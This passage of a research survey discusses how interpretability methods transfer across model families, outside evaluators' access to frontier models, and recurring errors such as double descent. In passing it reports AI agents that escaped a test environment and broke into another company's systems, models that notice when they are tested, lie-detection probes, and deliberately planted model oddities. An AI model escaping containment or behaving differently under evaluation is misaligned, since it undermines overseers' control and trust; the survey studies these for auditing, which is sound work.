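Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion preserves more of the old mechanism when the answer depends only on earlier text, as in the first two tasks, and reorganises it when the answer depends on the whole sequence. The shift to early layers supports this well, because it appeared in both pairs of models and at every number of connections they tried from 50 to 1,000. The overlap is weaker evidence, because Dream shared more connections with Qwen on filling gaps than on names, and DiffuLLaMA shared few with LLaMA-2 on any task.

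Ablating the connections that Qwen and Dream shared on the name task cut accuracy to 28.1%, while ablating the same number of other connections left it at about 92%. The analysis covers only examples that both models in a pair solved, about a fifth of the arithmetic problems. Conversion changed the objective, the training data and the way of generating text at once, so it is unclear which of them moved the computation.

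The largest such model with a published study of its internals is DiffusionGemma, Google's open diffusion model, which repeatedly revises a whole block of text. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) suspect that many standard tools will apply to it directly, since most of it is an ordinary transformer. But in their one trial inside the network, they struggled to make the logit lens work on its intermediate layers. The lens did work on the information passed from one revision to the next. Keeping only tokens with a probability above 3% there did not lower the model's scores on tests of programming, mathematics and science.

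One paper lists activation patching between revisions as an open problem. Such patching could matter for cases like one the paper describes, in which the model continued a number sequence but had to write "Gold" in place of certain 3s. The model sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the later numbers, and only then replaced it, so the final text lacked a number that the answer depended on.

### Patching when the model chooses its experts

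DiffusionGemma is also a mixture of experts, which complicates patching in another way. In an ordinary transformer, a patched activation passes through the same later weights as the original would have. Barez and colleagues point out that in a mixture of experts, the patch may change which experts the later layers select. The output then reflects both the patched information and the switch to different weights.

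Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and a gate runs expert A if the first is larger and expert B if the second is. Expert A adds the numbers, and expert B subtracts the second from the first. For the activation (2, 1.5), expert A runs and gives 3.5. A patch that changes the second number to 2.5 makes the gate choose expert B, which gives −0.5. If the experimenter had forced the gate to keep expert A, the output would have been 4.5. The patch raises the output by 1 when the expert is held fixed, and the switch to expert B then lowers it by 5. An experimenter who saw only the total change of −4 would get the sign of the first effect wrong.

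Running the patch twice, once with the original experts held fixed and once with the gate free to choose, would separate the patch's direct effect from its effect through the choice of experts. Pearl similarly separated a drug's direct effect from the effect of the aspirin patients take for the headaches it causes. Attribution patching would miss the switch in this example, because its gradient is computed only through the expert that ran. Patches in ordinary transformers can also change later attention weights, but those weights shift gradually, while a tiny change can make a gate replace an entire subnetwork.

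Barez and colleagues argue from the design of mixture-of-experts models that patches can change the routing, but they do not measure how often this happens. They add that layers with 8 to 256 or more experts allow so many routes that circuits also become harder to find.

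## What each method needs from a model

Gate statistics, class activation maps and displays of attention weights each require a component that only some networks have. The six methods with longer records of use rely on properties that nearly every trained network has, though they don't all rely on the same ones.

| Method | Outputs or loss | Reading activations | Changing activations | Gradients or second derivatives | Training data | Repeated training |
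|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning curves | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Probing | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Ablation | yes | for average or resampled values | yes | no | no | no |
| Causal intervention | yes | yes | yes | for attribution patching only | no | no |
| Curvature analysis | yes | for layer-wise compression only | no | yes | a sample | no |
| Influence functions | yes | in some versions | no | yes | yes | only as a check |

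These requirements cannot be ranked from least to most demanding. Learning curves need nothing from inside the model, but they need control over its training, which often takes more compute than anything else in the table. Someone who has only a finished model can probe it with little compute but cannot plot its learning curve.

An experimenter can measure the curvature of a model's loss on any text, but needs text from the training data to measure the curvature of the training loss. Granziol and Juarev did not have that data for their largest model.

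### The access explanation

One explanation for why these methods lasted is that a method can be used on any model family whose models have everything it needs. A recurrent network, a transformer and a state-space model process text differently, but all three have a loss, activations, gradients and a training set. This would explain why all six methods have been used on transformers.

The explanation also works for older model families. A decision tree has an error and a training set, so researchers can draw its learning curve, and many have. But moving one of the tree's thresholds slightly usually changes no predictions, so the gradient with respect to a threshold is zero almost everywhere. Curvature analysis and the classical influence formula therefore can't usefully be applied to the thresholds.

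Some methods need a part that only certain architectures have. Forget-gate statistics, for example, require a network with forget gates. Grad-CAM is the clearest case of relaxing such a requirement, because it replaced one part that CAM needed with gradients and so worked on many more convolutional networks. Influence estimation needs a fixed training set, which reinforcement learning lacks, so Liu and colleagues had to redefine influence before they could estimate it.

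A method's requirements do not always predict whether it will carry over to new model families. Deleting a network's smallest weights requires only the weights, which every family has, but this method failed on large language models. The formula from Optimal Brain Surgeon, which needs more from the model, carried over. Transformers have many attention weights, but this did not settle whether those weights explain a prediction.

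The access a model family gives a method can change. Mamba has no attention layer, but Ali and colleagues derived equivalent weights by algebra, so attention displays can be used on it too. Researchers can use access to predict whether a method will work on a new family only if they name the part it requires before they try it. Otherwise, they can explain any success or failure afterward by saying that access was found or missing.

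### Running and still measuring the same thing

An analysis method can run on a new model if it has the access it needs, but its results keep their original meaning only if its assumptions still hold. Similarly, a spring scale gives a reading on the Moon, but it shows about 10 kilograms for a 60-kilogram person because its markings are calibrated for the Earth's gravity.

Joshi and colleagues use the statistical term "estimand" for the quantity that would answer the researcher's question if computed exactly. The same procedure can have different estimands on different model families.

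| Method | Runs on later families | What the original reading assumes | Whether the assumption holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning curves | yes | a fixed body of data that the experimenter can sample | yes for ordinary training, no for reinforcement learning |
| Probing | yes | a probe too simple to learn the task by itself | varies, so each study needs a control |
| Ablation | yes | a neutral replacement value | zero did little harm in some image classifiers but a lot in GPT-2 |
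| Causal intervention | yes | later layers that keep the same weights after the swap | not if the swap changes the choice of experts |
| Curvature analysis | yes, with approximations | training that has reached a minimum | probably not for large language models |
| Influence functions | yes, with approximations | a single minimum that training has reached | yes for regularised logistic regression, no for most neural networks |

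Learning curves are portable in both respects for ordinary training, because error on a fixed test set means the same thing for a decision tree and a transformer. Probing is also portable in both respects, as long as researchers treat a probe's score as a measure of what can be read from the activations, not of what the network uses.

The other four methods run on later model families but need new checks or a new interpretation. Influence functions changed the most, because the formula that estimates the effect of retraining a logistic regression estimates a different quantity for a neural network. In GPTQ, curvature analysis now measures damage to one layer's output instead of damage to the network's task performance.

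Joshi and colleagues also checked how often researchers claim more than their methods support. For 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals, they compared the kind of evidence behind each claim with the kind its wording implies. Roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence. The figure is rough because most papers do not say what quantity they estimate, so Joshi and colleagues had to judge from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". Still, it suggests that a change of meaning could easily go unnoticed when a method moves to another model family.

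### Rival explanations

The methods may have lasted because they are simple and need little computation. Barez and colleagues write that probes are efficient but give only a coarse picture, while circuit discovery can require impractical amounts of computation on the largest models. They add that training cross-layer transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate a model's MLP layers in a more readable form, can take thousands of GPU-hours for a model with 9 billion parameters.

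The amount of compute a method needs does not explain why these six methods carried over to new model families and others did not. Colouring a sentence by its attention weights takes about as little compute as any analysis, yet it did not carry over. Influence functions are among the most compute-intensive methods, and they have been applied to models with 52 billion parameters. Compute better explains when a method arrives. Language models always had gradients, but influence functions reached the large ones only in 2023, after Grosse and colleagues found a way to approximate the curvature with less compute.

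Software also made access easier. Automatic differentiation applies the chain rule to each step of a program, so researchers no longer derive gradients by hand for every new architecture. Hooks are small functions that run when a chosen layer finishes and let an experimenter read or replace its output. Both probably sped up every move of a method to a new model family since about 2015. Software can also reduce access. For example, fast attention code could not compute second derivatives, so Kalra and colleagues used another measure of sharpness. Hooks cannot explain why some methods moved and others did not, because they make an attention weight or a forget gate as easy to read as any other activation.

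A third possibility is that the lasting methods answer questions that make sense for any learner, such as how error falls with more data or what happens when a part is missing. How long a forget gate stays open, by contrast, is a question only about models that have one. This explanation is close to the access explanation but distinct from it. Attention displays were an attempt to show which words mattered for a prediction, which is a general question, but they stayed tied to models with attention because they relied on reading that one part. A general question helps only if researchers can also answer it with parts that every family has.

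The most awkward rival explanation for the methods' survival is that they have had few real tests. Transformers have dominated language modelling since about 2018, and Barez and colleagues note that researchers have developed and tested most current methods on autoregressive transformers. The trials on Mamba, RWKV and diffusion models by Paulo, Catruna, Kong and their colleagues covered probes, lenses, steering, ablation and patching, but not curvature or influence functions. The diffusion models in these trials were also transformers, trained with a different objective.

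The dominance of transformers cannot fully explain why these methods lasted, because learning curves worked on decision trees, linear classifiers and convolutional networks before transformers existed. For the other five methods, there are only a few recorded independent moves between model families. These are enough to show that a method must have access to what it needs from a model, which is close to true by definition, but too few to show how much simplicity or generality helps a method last.

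### Why findings travel less well

A method only requires a model to have certain parts. A finding is the value a measurement takes on a particular model, and it depends on what training put into those parts. It can therefore change with the architecture, the data, the model's size or the way it was trained, even when the method stays the same. For example, the exponent of a learning curve is much smaller for language models than for digit classifiers, although the procedure for measuring it is almost the same.

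Findings can vary even when the training data stays the same. In Trott's study of heads that attend to the previous token, the Pythia models differed only in size and in the random seed that sets their starting parameters. Trott scored each head by averaging the attention that each token in a sentence, from the second onwards, gives to the one before it. A head with values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 on a four-token sentence scores 0.8.

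Trott computed these scores on ten English stories at 16 points during training. A single smooth function of the training step explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score. Individual models' score curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between two seeds of the same model size and 0.95 between different sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more sharply, and their strongest heads scored higher.

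The heads' locations were much less consistent. In the smallest model (14 million parameters), the heads tended to form in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. A head's position within its layer is also arbitrary, so a claim about "head 2 in layer 4" is unlikely to hold for another seed. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions, so the study does not show whether their function replicates.

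*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of training most clearly. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known oddity so they can check whether an analysis method finds it. The team used three harmless oddities: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

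The team trained each oddity into versions of OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 with about one billion parameters. Some models learned it from example conversations, some from documents that contained it indirectly, and some from pairs of better and worse answers. The team ran each type of training both with and without unrelated text mixed in. In a seventh version, they worked the oddity into the preference data from the original model's own training, which is closer to how an unwanted trait might arise.

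A model that shows its oddity more often is easier to catch, which could have distorted the comparison. The team therefore adjusted the training until nearly all versions of an OLMo or Gemma model with a given oddity showed it at rates within 6 percentage points of a reference version. They then used the resulting 61 models as teachers for 96 students. Each student was built on the base model its teacher didn't use, and learned the oddity only from the teacher's answers.

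One of the four methods was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. The team gave it activations from texts unrelated to the oddity and counted how often its answers led to the right description.

| Models | Oddity correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Trained directly | 41.1% |
| Students of all the trained models | 16.3% |
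| Students of models trained on example conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of models trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of models trained on answer pairs | 5.6% |

The oracle had the same access to every model, and the models behaved alike, but its success varied widely depending on how they were trained. The ranking of the training methods also changed from one oddity to another and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. The more realistic seventh version was usually among the hardest to interpret.

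Minder and colleagues had found that mixing in unrelated data reliably hid an oddity from their methods, but this result also failed to carry over. In eight comparisons on OLMo models, Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing clearly lowered the oracle's accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

Random variation in training does not seem to explain these differences. When the team reshuffled the training data twice for the cake models, the scores barely changed. But those models were hard to interpret in every version, so their scores had little room to vary. The models were also very small, and none of the oddities was dangerous. Still, the results give little reason to expect a method's success rate on one set of modified models to predict its success rate on another, let alone on a trait that nobody planted.

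### What outsiders can reach in closed models

A model may have every part that a method needs, but its owner may not give others access to those parts. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the consequence with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. A magnet reveals the difference, but looking at the filings or weighing them does not. Similarly, what researchers can find out about a model depends on how they can interact with it.

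*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three levels. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats training data and source code as a separate kind of access, which an outsider may lack even with full access to the model's internals. The following comparison uses these categories to describe what each of the six methods requires.

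| Access | What an outsider can do | Methods it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | none of the six |
| Grey-box | see token probabilities and some activations, and train the model further on chosen data | probing, and learning curves for the further training |
| White-box | see and change all activations, and see gradients | ablation, causal intervention and curvature analysis |
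| White-box with training data | compute gradients on the original training examples | influence functions |
| Control of the full training | train new versions from scratch | learning curves for the model itself |

Black-box access may include copies of the model saved at different points in training. Testing them shows how performance changes over training (a training curve), but not how it depends on the amount of training data (a learning curve).

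Labels such as "grey-box" are not standard, so they can mislead. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for access to a deployed system's logs, instructions and tool records but not the model's internals, so a grey-box investigator could not probe the model. The paper's typical black-box investigator is an outside regulator who arrives after an incident.

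In early 2026, outside evaluators were mostly at the bottom of this table. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators often had only black-box access, for days rather than weeks. The evaluation company Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days in most cases. Companies have reasons to be cautious about giving more access, since even token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could run deeper tests through an interface while the parameters stay on the company's servers.

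Government testers depend on the same goodwill. In April 2026 the UK institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that testing before release was still voluntary in Britain in August, though the AI minister did not rule out legislation.

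Outside evaluators gained more access to models during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. Under the scheme Charnock and colleagues use, reading raw reasoning still counts as black-box access. In September the heads of leading companies promised "embedded" assessments, in which outsiders have much the same access as employees. By mid-October Anthropic had begun giving a METR team such access, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

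OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one of them, which places six Apollo staff inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. Full employee-like access could in principle allow all six methods, so the scope of each agreement matters more than whether it is called "embedded".

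In an earlier inquiry, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the researchers' report. Under those terms, the researchers could not have used any of the six methods on that model.

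Goyal and colleagues also measured how much deeper access to a model helps in detecting its lies. They trained probes on four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, varying the number of example conversations and the number of layers whose activations the probe received. With 3,000 conversations but no activations, the average AUROC was 0.90. With only 100 conversations and the activations of a single layer near the output, it was 0.92, and with 3,000 conversations and that layer it reached 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. At least for this task, access to one layer therefore gives an auditor most of the benefit of deeper access.

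The benefit was smaller on kinds of lies the probes hadn't been trained on. With all the data and access, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind they were trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. For one kind, giving the probes access to more of the model made them worse.

Auditors may also need access to a model's internals to check whether a company is answering them honestly. In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who answers an auditor's question with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the final yes-or-no prediction did no better than guessing, however many questions they asked, while those who saw the hidden layers did clearly better. The models were small classifiers, so the gain may differ for language models.

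Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to activations because models increasingly notice when they are being tested. Using probes and a tool that puts activations into words, Anthropic's own analysis of one Mythos version found signs of this awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in only 0.8%. Apollo asks that outside evaluators get the same kinds of access as the developer's own testers, including the ability to steer activations.

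Researchers without such an agreement can use open models. If a company releases only the weights, as with Llama, they can still probe, ablate, patch and measure curvature. OLMo's makers also publish the training data and procedure, so researchers can compute influence functions and, with enough computing power, learning curves. But what they find in an open model may not hold for a closed one.

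## Old mistakes repeated on new architectures

Researchers with all the access a method needs can still repeat errors that its earlier users had already found and explained. In the cases below, a known problem recurred with a newer kind of model or training.

| Problem | Earlier description | Met again |
|---|---|---|
| Test error peaks when the number of examples is close to the number of parameters | 1989, linear classifiers | 2018 and 2019, neural networks and random forests |
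| An analysis gives high scores even on an untrained network | 2018, probes and image heatmaps | 2025, sparse autoencoders |
| Training examples with large gradients look influential whatever they taught | 2022, ordinary training | 2026, reinforcement learning |

### The peak in test error

Most learning curves fall steadily, but some rise to a sharp peak before they fall again. Even a linear model trained on noisy data can produce such a peak. Suppose taxi fares follow a true rate of £2 per kilometre plus random extras, and the training set is a single ride of 0.1 kilometres that cost £0.70 instead of £0.20. The model fare = w × distance fits this ride exactly only when w = 7, and it then predicts £21 for a 3-kilometre ride that should cost £6.

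More data improves the model. If the training set also contains a 3-kilometre ride for £6, the best-fitting w is about 2.01. More surprisingly, adding a second parameter also helps. With fare = w₁ × distance + w₂, infinitely many pairs of weights fit the single short ride. Gradient descent starting from zero converges to the pair with the smallest sum of squares, here w₁ = 0.07 and w₂ = 0.69. This model predicts £0.90 for the longer ride, which is £5.10 too low, while the one-parameter model's prediction was £15 too high. The error is worst when the model has just enough parameters to fit the noisy examples exactly.

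Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, gives formulas for a linear model with d parameters and n examples, assuming independent, normally distributed inputs. If the squares of the true weights add up to 1 and the noise has variance σ², the error on new data, beyond the unavoidable noise, is approximately

(1 − n/d) + σ²·n/(d − n) when n is below d

σ²·d/(n − d) when n is above d

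The term 1 − n/d comes from the part of the true weights that the examples leave undetermined, so it shrinks as data arrives. The terms with σ² measure how much noise ends up in the weights, and they grow without limit as n approaches d. With 1,000 parameters and σ² = 0.01, the formulas give:

| Training examples | Error beyond the noise |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.19 |
| 990 | 1.00 |
| 1,010 | 1.00 |
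| 1,100 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0.01 |

Someone who trained on 900 examples and then on 990 would see the error grow fivefold and might conclude that more data harms this kind of model.

Researchers knew about this peak long before deep learning. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, trace it to 1989, when Vallet and colleagues found it in experiments with linear classifiers on artificial data. Vallet and colleagues also showed that regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, helps. In 1990 Opper and colleagues proved that, in certain settings with very many parameters, the error falls as soon as the number of examples moves away from the number of parameters in either direction. In 2000 Duin found similar curves on real data by fixing the number of examples and varying the number of input features.

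The peak became widely known as part of "double descent", the name Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) gave the pattern in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. As a model grows, its test error falls, rises to a peak at the size where the model can just fit its training set, and then falls again. They found the pattern in random forests and small neural networks as well as in models close to linear regression. For a network trained on 4,000 images of handwritten digits in ten classes, the peak came near 40,000 parameters, one for each combination of image and class.

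Textbooks had taught that a model with zero training error will usually do badly on new data, so the second fall in error mattered in practice. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) derives the exact size of this fall for a linear problem in which many features each matter a little and the model uses a random selection of them. With 40 examples, 100 relevant features and little noise, the formula gives an expected squared error of 1.04 with no features, 1.7 with 20, 25.7 with 38, 1.6 with 60 and 0.67 with all 100. The largest model has the lowest error, although it has two and a half times as many parameters as examples. If the experimenter knew in advance which features were most useful and added those first, the best model would have no more parameters than examples, in line with older statistical advice.

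Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, then found the peak in test error in modern deep networks, both as the model grew and as training went on longer. They also identified cases in which even four times as much data made test performance worse. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Deep double descent*, lists convolutional networks and transformers among the affected models when they are trained without regularisation or early stopping.

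Belkin and colleagues had suggested that earlier researchers overlooked double descent. Loog and colleagues replied that earlier researchers had noticed it, but agreed that the new work went significantly beyond linear models. *Deep Double Descent*, a 2019 post by Nakkiran's team on the blog Windows on Theory, traces the pattern to Belkin and colleagues and to still earlier work.

### The missing untrained network

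A high score from an analysis method shows what a network learned in training only if an untrained network would score lower. Repeating the analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights tests this directly. Hewitt and Liang's control task is different because it keeps the trained network and randomises the labels.

A probe can score highly on a network with random weights because such a network rarely gives two different words the same activations. With enough labelled examples, the probe can memorise each word's part of speech, as it memorises random labels in a control task. Suppose a probe reaches 95% on a trained network and 90% on an untrained one, and always guessing the most common label gives 20%. The probe on the trained network beats guessing by 75 points, but training accounts for only 5 of them.

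Zhang and Bowman made this comparison for recurrent networks in 2018. Probes did strikingly well at grammatical tagging on LSTMs with random, frozen weights, but the effect disappeared when the probes had less training data. That fits the explanation above, since a probe that has seen few words cannot build a dictionary. In 2019 Wieting and Kiela used random encoders to combine pretrained word vectors into sentence vectors, and reported that trained encoders gained surprisingly little over them. Belinkov lists several more studies from 2018 to 2020 that used random networks as a baseline, and concludes that researchers should judge scores on trained networks against that baseline.

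Adebayo and colleagues introduced the same check for image classifiers in 2018. They replaced a classifier's trained weights with random ones and tested whether its saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered for its answer, changed. If a map hardly changes, it cannot be explaining what the network learned. Some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, failed this test, while Grad-CAM passed. Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing maps to the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without any training. The outlines look like a sensible explanation because the classifier should usually be looking at the object.

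Passing the test is only weak evidence that a map is informative. Binder and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that uninformative maps score well on it, because a map of random noise also changes when the weights change.

Seven years after the first of these studies, researchers still did not routinely make the comparison for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few entries, called latents, from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one understandable concept. To check this at scale, they have a language model describe the texts that activate a latent, and score how well the description predicts when the latent is active.

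Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of many sizes and on copies with randomised weights. In many settings, the autoencoders trained on the random copies had similar description scores and reconstructed activations about as well. For example, a latent that switches on only for the word "dog" has a simple and accurate description, but a random network can produce it because the word is already in the input.

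Sparse autoencoders may still find something of value in trained models despite this result, because two sets of latents can have the same average score even if one represents single words and the other represents ideas the model had to learn. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing trained models with random networks and measuring how abstract the latents are. The random-network baseline needed no adaptation because both the probing studies and Heap and colleagues analysed the activations of language models.

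### Gradient size mistaken for influence

Many methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data score each training example by the dot product of its gradient and the behaviour's gradient. This score depends on the lengths of the two gradients as well as how well they line up. If the behaviour's gradient is (1, 0), a training example with the gradient (10, 30) scores 10 and one with the gradient (2, 0) scores 2. The first example ranks higher because its gradient is longer, although most of that gradient points elsewhere and the second example's gradient lines up exactly with the behaviour's.

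Hammoudeh and Lowd described this problem in 2022 for ordinary training, where examples with a high loss dominated the rankings. They proposed dividing by the vector lengths, which gives the cosine similarity. Here it is 0.32 for the first example and 1 for the second. However, this normalization may favour very short texts, as Sindlinger and colleagues suspected.

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, met the problem again in reinforcement learning in October 2026. The study tests existing attribution methods on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and releases the test as open software under the name BehaviorTrace. Nautiyal planted a behaviour with a known cause:

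1. Train the model briefly on ten examples that pair the nonsense word "frobnitz" with the nonsense word "QZXBT".
2. Continue for 1,000 steps with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several responses to the same prompt and training favours those that earn more than the group's average reward.
3. During the first 200 of these steps, pick about half of the responses at random and give a large bonus to any of them that contain "QZXBT".

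The responses that received the bonus are the training data that strengthened the behaviour. When Nautiyal removed such responses and retrained in a closely matched earlier setup, the share of test prompts that triggered the behaviour fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other responses changed nothing.

Each attribution method then ranked the training responses. The score is the share of correct responses among the top k, where k is the number of boosted responses. Nautiyal added a control that ranks responses only by gradient size, regardless of the behaviour.

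| Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| Cosine similarity to the behaviour | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| TracInCP (products summed over saved models) | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |

Ranking by size alone scored 4.2 to 4.5 times chance. In two of the three runs, it beat every method that looked for the behaviour, though only by 0.018 and 0.004. An experimenter who compared the methods only with random ranking would have concluded that they worked.

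This happens because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 8 become about −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. If all four rewards are equal, every adjusted reward is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. The planted bonus created differences in reward, so the steps that contained it tended to have large gradients, whichever behaviour it rewarded.

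These scores use one gradient per training step, shared by all the responses in that step. Among the early steps that changed the model, every method, including random ranking, scored within about 0.03 of chance. The methods could identify which steps trained the model but could not distinguish the responses within a step. Hammoudeh and Lowd's remedy, cosine similarity, gave the same scores as the plain product to three decimals.

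Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each of a set of new responses and found another confound. By that point 82% to 93% of the responses contained "QZXBT", so a response without it was unusual for the model. Ranking responses by how probable the model found them did at least as well as any gradient method. After Nautiyal corrected for this, the results varied by run. The AUROC for gradient direction was 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629, and for gradient size it was 0.726, 0.524 and 0.737. On new responses from the second model, the AUROC for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which was no longer distinguishable from chance.

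One signal held in all three runs. The gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens alone had a cosine of 0.11 to 0.30 with the gradient of the behaviour when Nautiyal computed the latter from places where the word actually occurred in responses. The cosine was near zero or negative when the target was an artificial response that began with the word.

The study covers one small model, three runs, one algorithm and one planted word, and the analysis of individual responses uses one saved model from each run. The original responses were no longer available, so Nautiyal generated new ones. The explanation based on scaled rewards may not hold for algorithms that scale rewards differently. Results could also differ for a behaviour such as flattery, which is spread over a whole response rather than limited to a single odd word.

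### Why the warnings do not travel

An influence formula or a probe takes only a few lines of code, and that code returns a number for any network with gradients or activations, trained or not. The control is usually a separate experiment in someone else's paper, and running it takes extra work. Comparing the results with those from an untrained network means training every probe or autoencoder twice, and the comparison will probably make the original result less impressive.

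Research communities also use different names for the same thing. Viering and Loog list "peaking", the "Hughes phenomenon" and "double descent" as names for related curves. They describe much of the work on learning curves as "scattered and incidental". The physics papers plotted error against the ratio of examples to parameters, while Belkin and colleagues plotted it against model size. Someone who searched for one term or one kind of graph could easily miss the others.

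Numerical analysts had their own version of double descent. In *Double Descent*, Trefethen (2026) fits polynomials to 51 points on a smooth curve. The largest error exceeds 10 million at degree 50, where the polynomial first passes through every point, and falls again at higher degrees. The theory behind the rise dates from 1901 and the technique behind the fall from the 1970s. Trefethen asks whether anyone connected the two before 2019. Duin had done so for linear classifiers by 2000.

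Good practice can also hide a problem. Belkin and colleagues point out that statisticians usually regularised flexible models and neural-network researchers usually stopped training when the test error stopped improving. Both habits flatten the peak in test error. Classical work on linear models used a small, fixed set of features, so it never reached the region beyond the peak. People who have never seen a problem have no reason to warn others about it, and it reappears when someone drops the habit that suppressed it.

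Ignorance does not explain every case. Nautiyal knew Hammoudeh and Lowd's work and built the control because of it. Some checks have also carried over well to new models, such as testing a scaling law on runs larger than those it was fitted to. The three cases here all involve a problem that recurred, so they cannot show how often that happens. There are other such cases. Plaut showed in 1995 how the effects of damaging a network can mislead researchers, more than twenty years before researchers began removing single attention heads from transformers.

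### Problems that were new

Some failures on new models have no older counterpart. Experimenters could not have learned from the recurrent networks of the 1990s that a patch may switch a model to different experts. Even the familiar peak changed when researchers moved from linear to nonlinear models. *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (2020) examines whether the old linear peak and the one in neural networks are the same phenomenon. Viering and Loog report that one peak can occur where the number of examples equals the number of inputs and another where it equals the number of parameters, depending on how nonlinear the network is.

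Diffusion models for images, which learn to remove noise from pictures, depart further from the older pattern. Training shows them each picture with many noise patterns, about 2,000 in standard setups. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, solved a simple model of this process and trained image networks with 29,000 to 240 million parameters on photographs of faces. In the simple model, test error peaks at a size proportional to the number of pictures times the number of noise patterns per picture. With 1,000 pictures and 2,000 noise patterns each, the peak moves from a size on the order of 1,000 to one on the order of 2 million. But the test error starts to rise much earlier, at a size set by the number of pictures alone, so a network far below the peak can already be overfitting.

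In the diffusion models, the error fell again after the peak but levelled off above its earlier minimum, because larger networks came closer to a function that reproduces the training pictures. In ordinary regression, the largest models often do best, but concluding from double descent that a bigger model is safe would have been a mistake here. Early stopping, the remedy from 1989, still worked, and large networks trained with it did better than networks of any size trained without it.
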